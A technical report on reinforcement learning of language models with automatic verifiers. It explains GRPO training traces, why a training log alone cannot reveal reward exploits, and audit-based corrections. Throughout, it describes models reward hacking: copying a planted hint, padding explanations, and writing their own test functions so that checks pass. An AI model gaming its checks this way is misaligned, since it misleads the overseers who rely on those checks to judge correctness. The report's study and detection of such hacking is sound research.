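# Telling Reward Exploitation from Exploration Failure in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

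## How the training works and what the five traces record

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its responses with an automatic checker, the verifier, and using an optimizer to make high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics, the verifier usually extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. In programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the method spread with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models are now trained with some version of it.

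A run can last hundreds or thousands of steps. Engineers follow it by plotting quantities that the training software logs, and each resulting curve is called a trace. This report uses five traces: policy entropy (how evenly the model distributes probability among possible next words), the training reward, the score from an independent second verifier, the length of the responses, and the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt.

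An odd curve usually has more than one possible cause. A sharp rise in reward may mean that the model has learned the task, or that it has found a kind of answer the checker wrongly accepts. If the reward stalls, the model may have stopped trying new answers, or rounding errors may have corrupted the updates. These causes need different remedies, and tightening the checker, for example, does not fix rounding errors.

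### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a lighter variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do on a prompt. GRPO instead has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers with one another.

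A step runs as follows. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model (the policy) writes a group of G responses to each, often 8 or 16. The training verifier gives each response a reward r_i, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the G rewards of that group alone. The optimizer then pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in responses with a positive advantage and pushes down the probability of every token in the others.

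If four responses receive rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the one accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected response gets −0.58. The training step therefore reinforces an accepted response more strongly when fewer responses in its group are accepted, whether that response is correct or is a wrong answer the checker failed to catch.

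Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far training changes the policy. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the clipping rule in full. The trainer divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model generated the response. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the favored direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. The KL penalty is applied to the KL divergence to the reference, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. According to *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for Hugging Face's open-source implementation, the penalty is zero by default and the trainer logs the divergence only when the penalty is switched on, so many runs have no KL curve.

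The advantage formula uses only the rewards the verifier returned, not whether the answers are actually correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

### What can lie behind an odd curve

An exploit is a response that the training verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. Rewards checked by a program can be exploited because the checks are narrow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer accepts a guess with invented reasoning. Some verifiers also accept responses that are plainly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker that found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They also cite language models acting as judges that approved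 a response consisting of a single colon. Such a flaw matters for training only if the policy can produce the triggering response often enough for the updates to reinforce it. Random verifier errors mostly slow learning down.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use arithmetic to show how a rising reward can conceal an exploit. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and let q be the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, correct responses make up p(1 − q) of all responses. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward curve gains 20 points, but the rate of correct responses falls from 0.54 to 0.48.

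Exploration failure is a different problem, in which the policy stops sampling varied responses before it has found the good ones. It can happen even when the verifier is sound throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes the feedback loop behind it. Rewarding high-scoring responses concentrates probability on them, so the policy produces fewer alternatives and is less likely to find a better response. In the first version of the paper's example search agent, entropy fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

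Convergence produces much the same narrowing as exploration failure, because a model that has learned to solve a problem has less reason to vary its answer. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) note in *RAGEN-2* that falling entropy may simply reflect a model growing more specialized and confident. The narrowing is exploration failure rather than convergence if better responses existed that the policy never tried, but a log of the responses it did try does not record whether they existed.

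A model can also overfit its training prompts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For the first five passes, the success rate on training problems and the accuracy on MATH-500, a separate test set, both rose. After that, the training success rate kept rising, from 68.69% to 77.06%, while test accuracy stayed at around 72%. Overfitting can explain this gap without any cheating, since the model really was getting better at those particular problems. Overfitting can also look worse than it is. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained on a single problem was, by step 1,860, mixing correct working on that problem with meaningless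 text. Its response to a test problem was still normal, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 74%.

In numerical destabilization, training breaks down because of rounding, mismatched software or overly large updates. The common case is a sampler–trainer mismatch. Many setups generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another, built for precision. The two should assign identical probabilities to every token, but Hugging Face explains that differences in precision and hardware-specific shortcuts make the probabilities differ. The updates then treat responses from one distribution as if they came from another, and the resulting bias has destabilized training in several reports. None of the five traces measures the mismatch directly; they show only the damage it does to training.

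### Entropy, reward and length

Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. At each position it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, and is in nats if the logarithm is natural. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give the maximum entropy, 0.693 nats, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056. If the search agent's figures are in nats, its fall from 0.188 to 0.070 is like moving from probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.987 and 0.013 at every position in this two-token example. A real average, however, can combine many positions where the next token is nearly certain with a few where several tokens are plausible.

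The trainer can average these values in more than one way. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response first and then across responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) pools all the tokens. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each and another has 900 tokens at 0.1. The first method gives 0.30 nats and the second gives 0.14. Under pooling, average entropy can fall just because the confident responses got longer, so two published curves are comparable only if both used the same averaging method.

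The entropy calculation doesn't use the reward, so entropy is just as low for a model sure of an exploit as for one sure of the right answer. It also measures only the variety among responses to the same prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues found agents whose reasoning varied from sample to sample but hardly depended on the prompt, a condition they call template collapse, and entropy held steady through it. In their experiments, a measure of how much the reasoning depended on the prompt had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one training method drove entropy close to zero early on, but the resulting models still solved 61.0% of MATH-500 at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion.

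It is less clear how well entropy on the training prompts represents the policy on other prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that the estimate carries over well to unseen data. Yet *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) found that responses to prompts seen in training grow more alike, while responses to unseen prompts stay varied. Both findings can be true because the first is based on token probabilities and the second on edit distances between whole responses. Still, low entropy on training prompts looks like weak evidence that the policy has narrowed everywhere, and measuring entropy on a few unseen prompts takes little compute.

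The training reward is the mean of the training verifier's scores over the batch. With pass/fail scoring, it estimates the acceptance rate p. Many runs add up several reward functions, such as one for the answer and one for the required format, so the total can rise even if only the format score improves. The Hugging Face software logs each component beside the sum.

Response length is the mean number of tokens per response. It needs to be read alongside the share of responses that hit the token limit, because a response cut off in the middle often has no final answer for the verifier to find. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter run in which accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Over the same steps, responses reached the token limit, and the share containing a marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The reward curve alone would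 have shown only a collapse. The length trace shows that the collapse was linked to unfinished answers, though the two changes coincided and it remains open which came first. Truncation can also distort the entropy trace. When Hugging Face's setting for masking truncated responses is on, the logged entropy covers only the responses that finished.

### Reward spread and the split of its variance

Reward spread is the standard deviation of the rewards among several responses to one prompt. If the policy passes a prompt with probability p, the spread under pass/fail reward is √(p(1 − p)). It peaks at 0.5 when p is one half and is zero when p is 0 or 1. For a sampled group with k passes among G responses, substituting k/G for p gives √(k(G − k))/G.

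The group [0, 1, 0, 1] has a spread of 0.5, while [0, 0, 0, 0] and [1, 1, 1, 1] have a spread of zero. In a unanimous group every reward equals the mean, so the advantage formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that this expression is undefined and that implementations set the advantage to zero by convention. Others add a tiny constant to the denominator, which also gives zero. The model learns nothing from either unanimous group because neither contains both successes and failures to compare.

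Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this. For pass/fail rewards, the update from one prompt equals the group's spread multiplied by a difference: the average gradient of the accepted responses minus that of the rejected ones. The spread therefore sets how strongly the verifier's scores move the model on that prompt. Bay and Yearick also give the probability that all G responses in a group get the same score, p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's pass rate on the prompt. With eight responses, this is under 1% for a prompt the policy passes half the time and 43% for one it passes 90% of the time. It averages 44% over the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with measured solve rates. In live training, He et al. saw something similar, where 28–45% of batches gave no usable signal and neither the loss curve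 nor the accuracy curve showed this.

Spread is symmetric. All passes and all fails look the same, and one has to read it beside the mean reward. Whether it then adds anything depends on where the software computes it. Write p_x for the pass rate on prompt x and m for the mean of these over all prompts. The total variance of pass/fail rewards is m(1 − m), and it splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = mean of p_x(1 − p_x) + variance of p_x.

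The first part is the variance within prompts, and the second is the variance between prompts. A mean reward of 0.5 fixes the total variance at 0.25 but does not determine how much comes from each part.

| Pass rates behind a mean reward of 0.5 | Within prompts | Between prompts | Unanimous groups at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Half the prompts at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 43% |
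| Half the prompts at 1, half at 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

All three runs have the same reward curve at that moment, but the first is learning from nearly every prompt and the last has stopped learning.

A log may use the name reward_std for either quantity. An older edition of the Hugging Face manual defines it as the average standard deviation within reward groups, which would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0 for the three rows (slightly less in small groups). The current edition computes it over the full batch. With a single pass/fail reward, the full-batch figure is √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.5 in every row and adds no information to the reward curve. Readers of newer logs need frac_reward_zero_std instead, which is the fraction of samples whose group all received the same reward.

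Estimating the between-prompt variance also requires subtracting sampling noise. With eight responses per prompt, the group averages vary even when every prompt has the same pass rate. In the first row, where the true between-prompt variance is zero, this noise produces a variance of about 0.03. *p1* (2026), a study of system prompt optimization, does a similar subtraction to separate real differences between prompts from luck among responses.

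A within-prompt part near zero means that the policy gets the same verdict every time on each prompt. This can happen because the policy has converged, because it is stuck on one answer per prompt, right or wrong, or because it has found an exploit that always works.

### Held-out prompts and held-out verifiers

Entropy, training reward, length and spread are all computed from the policy's own samples and the training verifier's scores. Moya and colleagues prove that these data cannot in general reveal exploits, so the fifth trace must add outside information about correctness. The term "held-out" is imprecise here because it covers two checks that measure different things.

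| | Scored by the training verifier | Scored by a held-out verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | The training reward | Tests for exploits |
| Unseen prompts | Tests generalization | Tests for both at once |

Chen and colleagues detected their overfitting by comparing scores down the first column, where the tasks change but the scorer stays the same. The two scores in each row are for the same responses, so any difference between them comes from the scorers, not the difficulty of the tasks.

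In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. Each request has ten features, and the model must say whether the rule allows or blocks the request and which features settled the decision. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, few enough to compute exactly which features matter. One of the flawed verifiers used for training checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to settle the decision, so it did not penalize superfluous ones. After 150 steps of training with this verifier, the model scored 0.940 on it for rules the model had never seen. On the same rules, the model's score from the exact verifier was 0.667, down from 0.731 before training. The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. In one late example, it cited eight features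 when only three settled the decision.

The exploit generalized to unseen rules, so a team that tested the model on those rules with the training verifier would have reported excellent generalization.

In another of their runs, the verifier checked only the allow-or-block verdict. The reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and 137 of the 150 steps carried no learning signal. The exact verifier scored the explanations at 0.714, no better than at the start, even though the run looked finished from the reward and the spread.

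Few tasks have an exact verifier, so most held-out scores come from a stronger but fallible substitute. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as the reference for medical and scientific answers. It compared training under a weak verifier, which agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected was the informative measure, and some rejections persisted even under the strong verifier. New credits are useful to examine because a constant gap between two scorers may mean only that one is stricter, whereas an exploit that spreads through the policy should widen the gap.

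Gupta and Joshi recommend logging a trusted reward beside the training reward in every such study, and advise against relying on entropy as a sign of health. Their survey reports that the original tests of MBPP, a set of small programming tasks, accept 15.30% of samples that an extended test suite rejects, but on inspection only about half of those programs are wrong. Using the stricter tests as a held-out verifier, in place of a trusted reward, would therefore have overstated the problem roughly twofold. Language-model judges tend to understate it, because they make the same mistakes as one another. In one of the surveyed studies, nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. If one such judge is the training verifier and another is the held-out verifier, a response that fools the first has a fair chance of fooling the second, in which case no gap opens between their curves.

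## Theory: why the training log alone cannot reveal an exploit

Moya and colleagues prove that the other four traces cannot be guaranteed to replace a held-out verifier, even though the verifier takes extra work to build and run. Their paper derives when exploits spread during training, then shows that the same training record can arise whether or not the accepted responses are correct.

The analysis assumes that the verifier is a fixed rule that passes or fails each response and never fails a correct one. It also assumes that the policy follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, an idealization called gradient flow.

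### When reward rises and correctness falls

As before, p is the acceptance rate, q is the hacked share, and correct responses make up p(1 − q) of the total. The training reward equals p, so it doesn't depend on how the accepted responses divide between correct ones and exploits. Over training time t, correctness changes at the rate

d[p(1 − q)]/dt = (1 − q)·dp/dt − p·dq/dt.

The term (1 − q)·dp/dt is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses. The term p·dq/dt is the correctness lost because the accepted responses shift toward exploits. Correctness falls when the loss is larger than the gain:

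p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt.

In a run with p = 0.70 and q = 0.25, when the reward rises by one point, correctness falls only if the hacked share rises by more than about 1.07 points. If the hacked share rises by less than that, exploits are spreading while the model still gets better at the task.

Gradient flow never lowers the reward, because dp/dt equals the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient is zero, neither reward nor correctness changes, so any fall in correctness happens while the reward is rising. A falling reward curve in a real run must come from something this model leaves out, such as sampling noise, an oversized step or a harder batch of prompts.

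The definition of reward hacking used here comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2022), which calls a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Very few substitutes qualify, because across all randomized policies, any substitute that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant. That result guarantees only that there are two policies where moving from the first to the second raises the substitute and lowers the true reward. The inequality above describes when training actually makes such a move, and it needs to hold at only one moment.

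### What makes the hacked share grow

It is easier to follow the log odds of an exploit among accepted responses, z = log(q/(1 − q)), which rise and fall with q. Write G for the correct responses, H for the exploits and N for the rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. Moya and colleagues derive

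dz/dt = p(1 − p) × (leakage + hack bias), where

leakage = (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) and hack bias = q‖s_H − s_G‖².

Hack bias is never negative. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so a larger share pushes the model more strongly toward exploits, which can increase the share further.

Correctness-to-hack leakage can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct responses. For example, learning to finish answers in the required format helps exploits most if they are easier to format than real solutions. Negative leakage works against hack bias, so the hacked share grows only if the bias outweighs it.

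Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem with a short list of possible responses. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 exploits and 16 rejected responses, so they could compute every probability exactly. The runs started with an acceptance rate of two thirds and differed in the initial hacked share. In this setup, initial leakage is always −1 and initial hack bias is 4q.

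| Initial hacked share | Leakage + hack bias at the start | Correctness while the reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 + 2.0 = +1.0 | Fell throughout |

In the middle run, the share of exploits grew from the start, but at first acceptance grew fast enough to offset this. Replacing the linear policy with a small neural network gave the same three outcomes.

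Measuring the initial hacked share before training would not have been enough to forecast the outcome, though. With q held at 0.3, changing only the features of the *rejected* responses moved the initial leakage to +1 or −3. At +1, correctness rose briefly and then declined, while at −3 it never declined in the recorded range.

Training can also make an exploit less common. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits, using a verifier that accepted one designated wrong answer on each of 64 prompts. In theory, training to the optimum of a KL-penalized reward multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the exploit's share of accepted responses on each prompt does not change. In practice, the overall share fell from about 12.8% to 2.5% when each prompt had its own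 wrong answer. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share of this common wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points during training.

This happens because prompts share the model's parameters. Training on a prompt where a given wrong answer is rejected lowers that answer's probability on other prompts too, while training on a prompt where it is accepted raises that probability. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered.

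### Two assignments of correctness, one log

The impossibility proof uses assignments of correctness. An assignment is a rule that labels every possible response correct or incorrect. It agrees with the verifier if it labels every rejected response incorrect, and it may label the accepted ones either way.

Now compare two such assignments. Under one, all accepted responses are correct. Under the other, some of them are exploits. Run the same training program under both, with the same random numbers:

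1. Both runs start from the same model and draw the same prompts.
2. The same model with the same random numbers writes the same responses.
3. The verifier looks at the responses, not at the assignment, so it returns the same rewards.
4. The optimizer makes the same update, and the two models are still identical when the next step begins.

Repeating the argument at each step shows that the logs are identical for the whole run. If the random numbers vary, the logs still have the same probability distribution. This part of the theory holds for any procedure that uses only the verifier's scores, including GRPO with clipping and adaptive optimizers, so it doesn't require gradient flow.

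Moya and colleagues draw three consequences from it.

A monitor that uses only the log raises an alarm equally often under both assignments. If it catches exploits in 90% of runs under one assignment, it also raises false alarms in 90% of runs under the other.

Even a monitor that knows some accepted responses are exploits cannot tell which ones from the training log. Suppose the accepted responses include both correct responses and exploits, and swap the two labels on all of them. The new labels also agree with the verifier and also include exploits. Any guess about an accepted response is right under one labeling and wrong under the other, so under at least one labeling the monitor errs at least half the time.

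**Selective control.** A training method using only the training log also can't be guaranteed to make exploits rarer without making correct responses rarer. If the "exploit" and "correct" labels are swapped, an update that suppressed exploits now suppresses correct responses.

The proof deliberately assumes a broad log that contains every prompt, response, reward, token probability and gradient. It also includes anything computed from them, such as policy entropy, response length and reward spread. Combining these traces can't distinguish the two assignments, because the same calculation on identical logs gives the same result. A longer run can't distinguish them either. Scoring unseen prompts with the training verifier doesn't help, since the proof also covers further queries to that verifier. Of the five traces, only a score from a held-out verifier can differ between the two assignments.

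This limit applies only to exploits. A log can still show that a policy has narrowed, or that the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities for the same tokens, because these are facts about the model and the software.

*Wrong the Same Way* shows that training runs can end with similarly high rewards but very different true accuracy. Starting from the same model, the experimenters repaired the verifier in two ways that removed equally many errors. One repair removed a wrong answer accepted on all prompts, and the other removed wrong answers that were each accepted on a single prompt. The training reward ended at 0.973 or above in both cases, but true accuracy differed by 8 points on average at the lower learning rate and by 38 points at the higher one.

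The general idea is older than this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proved a "no free lunch" theorem for agents whose observed reward may be wrong. In its example, a robot gets a high reward for standing in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, but so may the reward for baking cakes, and the robot has no basis for preferring either without some assumption about how corruption works. Moya and colleagues state exactly which information is missing when the reward comes from a verifier.

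### Why penalties on the policy do not escape the limit

A KL penalty is a common safeguard against exploits, but it limits how far the policy moves, not in which direction. If K is the KL divergence to the reference model, measured in nats over whole responses, the probability of an exploit can differ from its value in the reference model by at most √(K/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at K = 0.02. At K = 2 it is 100 points, which allows any change in the probability.

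The bound is useful within its range only if we already know how often the reference model produces exploits, which requires checking its responses. A KL penalty can even do harm when training has made correct responses more likely relative to exploits, because it pulls the policy back toward the reference model and undoes that gain. In *Wrong the Same Way*, a strong KL penalty removed the suppression of prompt-specific exploits and cut true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

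Moya and colleagues also tried penalizing the size of the reward gradient in the bandit. They judged each run under two assignments with the labels swapped. With no penalty, training was selective at every recorded moment under one assignment and never under the other. With the strongest penalty, the pattern reversed, though updates were selective less than 25% of the time under the newly favored assignment. Tuning the penalty changed which assignment benefited, but the log cannot show which assignment is true.

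### A language model that copied the hint

Moya and colleagues ran a test outside the idealized setting, training the language model Qwen2-0.5B with ordinary GRPO updates. Each prompt gives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten are wrong, so a response that copies the hint passes.

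Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters trained the model on a mixture of demonstrations: 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt. On test prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The hacked share of accepted responses rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five runs, and a second mixture of demonstrations gave the same pattern.

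At 99.4% acceptance, at least 95% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. A model that has mastered the task would also produce near-perfect rewards with almost no spread.

The experiment shows that training amplifies an exploit, but not that the model would have found it unaided. The demonstrations had taught the model to copy the hint, and more than half of its accepted responses were already exploits when reinforcement learning began.

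### Audits as outside information

An audit shows whether one accepted response is correct. It rules out every assignment that gives that response the opposite label, which more data from the same verifier cannot do.

Finding a common exploit takes few audits. If a fraction q of the accepted responses are hacked and n accepted responses are audited at random, the chance that accurate audits find no exploit is (1 − q)ⁿ. A 95% chance of catching at least one exploit therefore requires 29 audits when q = 0.10 and 299 when q = 0.01.

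To correct the training, Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, uses the audited exploits to estimate the direction in which exploits become more likely. It removes the part of this direction that would also change the acceptance rate, and subtracts the rest from the ordinary update. To a first approximation, the acceptance rate then changes as it would under the ordinary update, so any probability taken from exploits goes to correct responses. When the method audits only some responses, it gives each exploit it finds a correspondingly larger weight. Every accepted response must have some chance of being audited, or a whole class of exploits could go undetected.

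| Training on the digit task | Audits per run | Acceptance | Correctness | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With every accepted response audited | about 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The run with a quarter audited and the run with no audits ended within 0.1 points of each other in acceptance but 93 points apart in correctness. The projection mattered less than the labels. Without the projection, correctness rose more slowly, reaching 65.6% after five rounds compared with 85.0% with it, but it ended at 98.4%.

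Auditing a random quarter may not be enough on harder tasks. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where a response could pass automatically by supplying its own test function. About a quarter of responses were exploits when the audits began. They audited about a third of the passing responses and gave each exploit they caught a lower reward than an ordinary failure. When they picked individual responses at random, exploits still made up 46–56% of responses late in training. When they started with the groups of responses that had the fewest passes, exploits fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, and the audits used about half as many labels.

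GRPO reinforces an uncaught exploit most strongly in groups where few responses pass. The training log records how many responses passed in each group, so auditors can use it to choose which groups to check, but not to predict what they will find.

Audits that feed into training also lose some of their value as a measurement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* notes that the trusted reward in its own experiments was no longer a neutral evaluator once audits had brought it into training. A team that uses audits to correct training therefore needs other checks, kept out of training, to judge the result.

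### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a worst-case statement. It rules out a monitor that works under every assignment agreeing with the verifier, including absurd ones, such as a rule that accepted answers are wrong whenever they have an even number of words. Engineers know more about their tasks than the theorem assumes. If that knowledge excludes one of the two assignments in the proof, the argument no longer applies, and a trace may be informative.

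*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) builds a detector on one such piece of knowledge, that cheating usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. The method cuts the model's reasoning off at various points and records how early it is enough to earn the reward. In mathematics, its detection results were more than 65% better than those of the strongest competing monitor, a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. The method needs no correctness labels, but it relies on cheating taking less reasoning, so it could miss an exploit that takes extra work, like the padded explanations in the access-control experiment. Diagnostics derived from a model of the training dynamics likewise depend on that model's assumptions.

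*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes a compact summary of each response's gradient and clusters the summaries. The clusters may separate exploits from honest solutions quite well, but because of the label-swapping problem, someone still has to inspect a few responses from each to learn which cluster contains the exploits.

The same applies to an engineer who reads sampled responses. The log contains the text, but the engineer needs knowledge of the task to judge that an answer is wrong. In the theorem's terms, reading responses is a form of auditing, and the reader can make mistakes. A held-out verifier is also limited by the accuracy of its labels.

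Prior knowledge about the *shape* of a curve is riskier, because only some exploits appear as a sudden change. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found an exploit with no such change. Training on MBPP's original tests rewarded wrong programs from the first steps, and their share stayed flat over 400 steps. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, with no matching gain on held-out tasks. It was more useful to sample programs from the model before training and count those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. These counts correlated at 0.80 with where the false rewards later appeared.

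The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response is false in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct; these had been rejected most often because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Dropping the assumption does not change the impossibility result, because it only adds possible assignments. But false rejections make a reward curve harder to interpret. Some policies learned to append the answer box that a checker looks for, which can raise the reward without any exploit, even though the model solves no more problems than before.

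The theory assumes a fixed verifier, meaning one that always gives the same response the same verdict. The verifier's error rate can still change as the policy's responses change. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, which worked without an answer key, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

If a team adds better tests mid-run, however, the reward rule changes, and the new tests add information about correctness. If reward drops sharply at that step on the same prompts and with the same policy, the drop is evidence that the old tests accepted wrong answers, provided the new tests don't reject correct ones.

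## Theory: diagnostics derived from a model of the training dynamics

Moya and colleagues assume nothing in their proof about what a healthy run looks like. If healthy runs all followed a known curve, a departure from it could be informative even without labels. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) derive such a curve by modeling the expected reward as a weight on a damped spring. They then propose four diagnostics, one each for reward hacking, loss of the learning signal, narrowing of the policy and unstable updates.

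### From fitted curves to a damped oscillator

The group began by fitting curves. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward rose slowly, then steeply, and leveled off about a fifth of the way through training. They described this with a logistic (S-shaped) curve. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, proposed a simpler law,

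R(t) = R∞(1 − exp(−t/M^0.3)),

where R∞ is the final reward and M is the model size. This curve is steepest at the start, so it has no slow phase, and the exponent 0.3 came from the data.

Ghosh and colleagues try to derive the shape instead. They make the mean-field assumption that the rate of change of the policy's expected reward p depends only on p, so dp/dt = g(p). The reward settles at one stable value, p*. They take the existence of p*, which lies above the reference model's reward, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).

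With a pass/fail verifier, p is the acceptance rate from the previous section. The oscillator model does not include the hacked share q, so it can't predict when exploits will spread. Any evidence of hacking has to come from comparing the model's curve with something else.

Let e = p − p* be the distance from the resting point. Training then follows

m·e″ + c·e′ + K·e = noise.

The stiffness K measures how strongly training pulls the reward toward p*. The mass m comes mainly from momentum, the fraction μ of its last step that the optimizer carries into the next one. The damping c resists oscillation. It shrinks when the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy, because the pull then reflects where the policy was some steps ago. If K_ref is that delay in steps and η is the learning rate,

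c = (1 − μ − KηK_ref)/η.

Group size G affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/G. Larger groups should leave the average curve unchanged and reduce the scatter around it.

If the damping is just strong enough to prevent overshoot, a run that starts from rest follows the reward law that Ghosh and colleagues fit to their data:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt).

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ is the plateau, and ω is the speed. The curve starts flat and is steepest at t = 1/ω, when the reward has risen 26% of the way from R₀ to R∞. By t = 3/ω, it has risen 80% of the way.

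### The experiment and the fit

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with a pass/fail check of the final answer. Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat are general chat models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is smaller and had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained each model with group sizes of 4 and 16 and with two random seeds, for two passes over the problems. They logged internal quantities at every step and held-out scores every 100 steps.

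The reward law fitted the seed-averaged training curves with an R² of at least 0.91 for every model and group size. The fitted plateau hardly changed with group size, as the theory predicts.

However, a good fit is weak evidence for the oscillator, because the training curves are smooth and S-shaped and the law has three free parameters. Nimmaturi and colleagues had already reported close fits with both a logistic curve and a power law.

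The slow start is also hard to explain with the theory. Ghosh and colleagues say that their small learning rate puts every run deep in the overdamped regime, where damping dominates inertia. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, their equations then give an inertial phase of only about ten steps, so a slow phase visible across a whole run needs another cause. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta had suggested a simpler one, which is that the policy rarely produces high-reward responses early in training and so has little to learn from.

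### Training progress against held-out progress

The hacking diagnostic compares the training reward with the reward on held-out prompts. On an exponential approach to a plateau, −log(R∞ − R(t)) is a straight line whose slope λ is the rate of approach. Ghosh and colleagues estimate this slope for both curves in a moving window and take the coupling ratio

ρ = λ_eval / |λ_train|.

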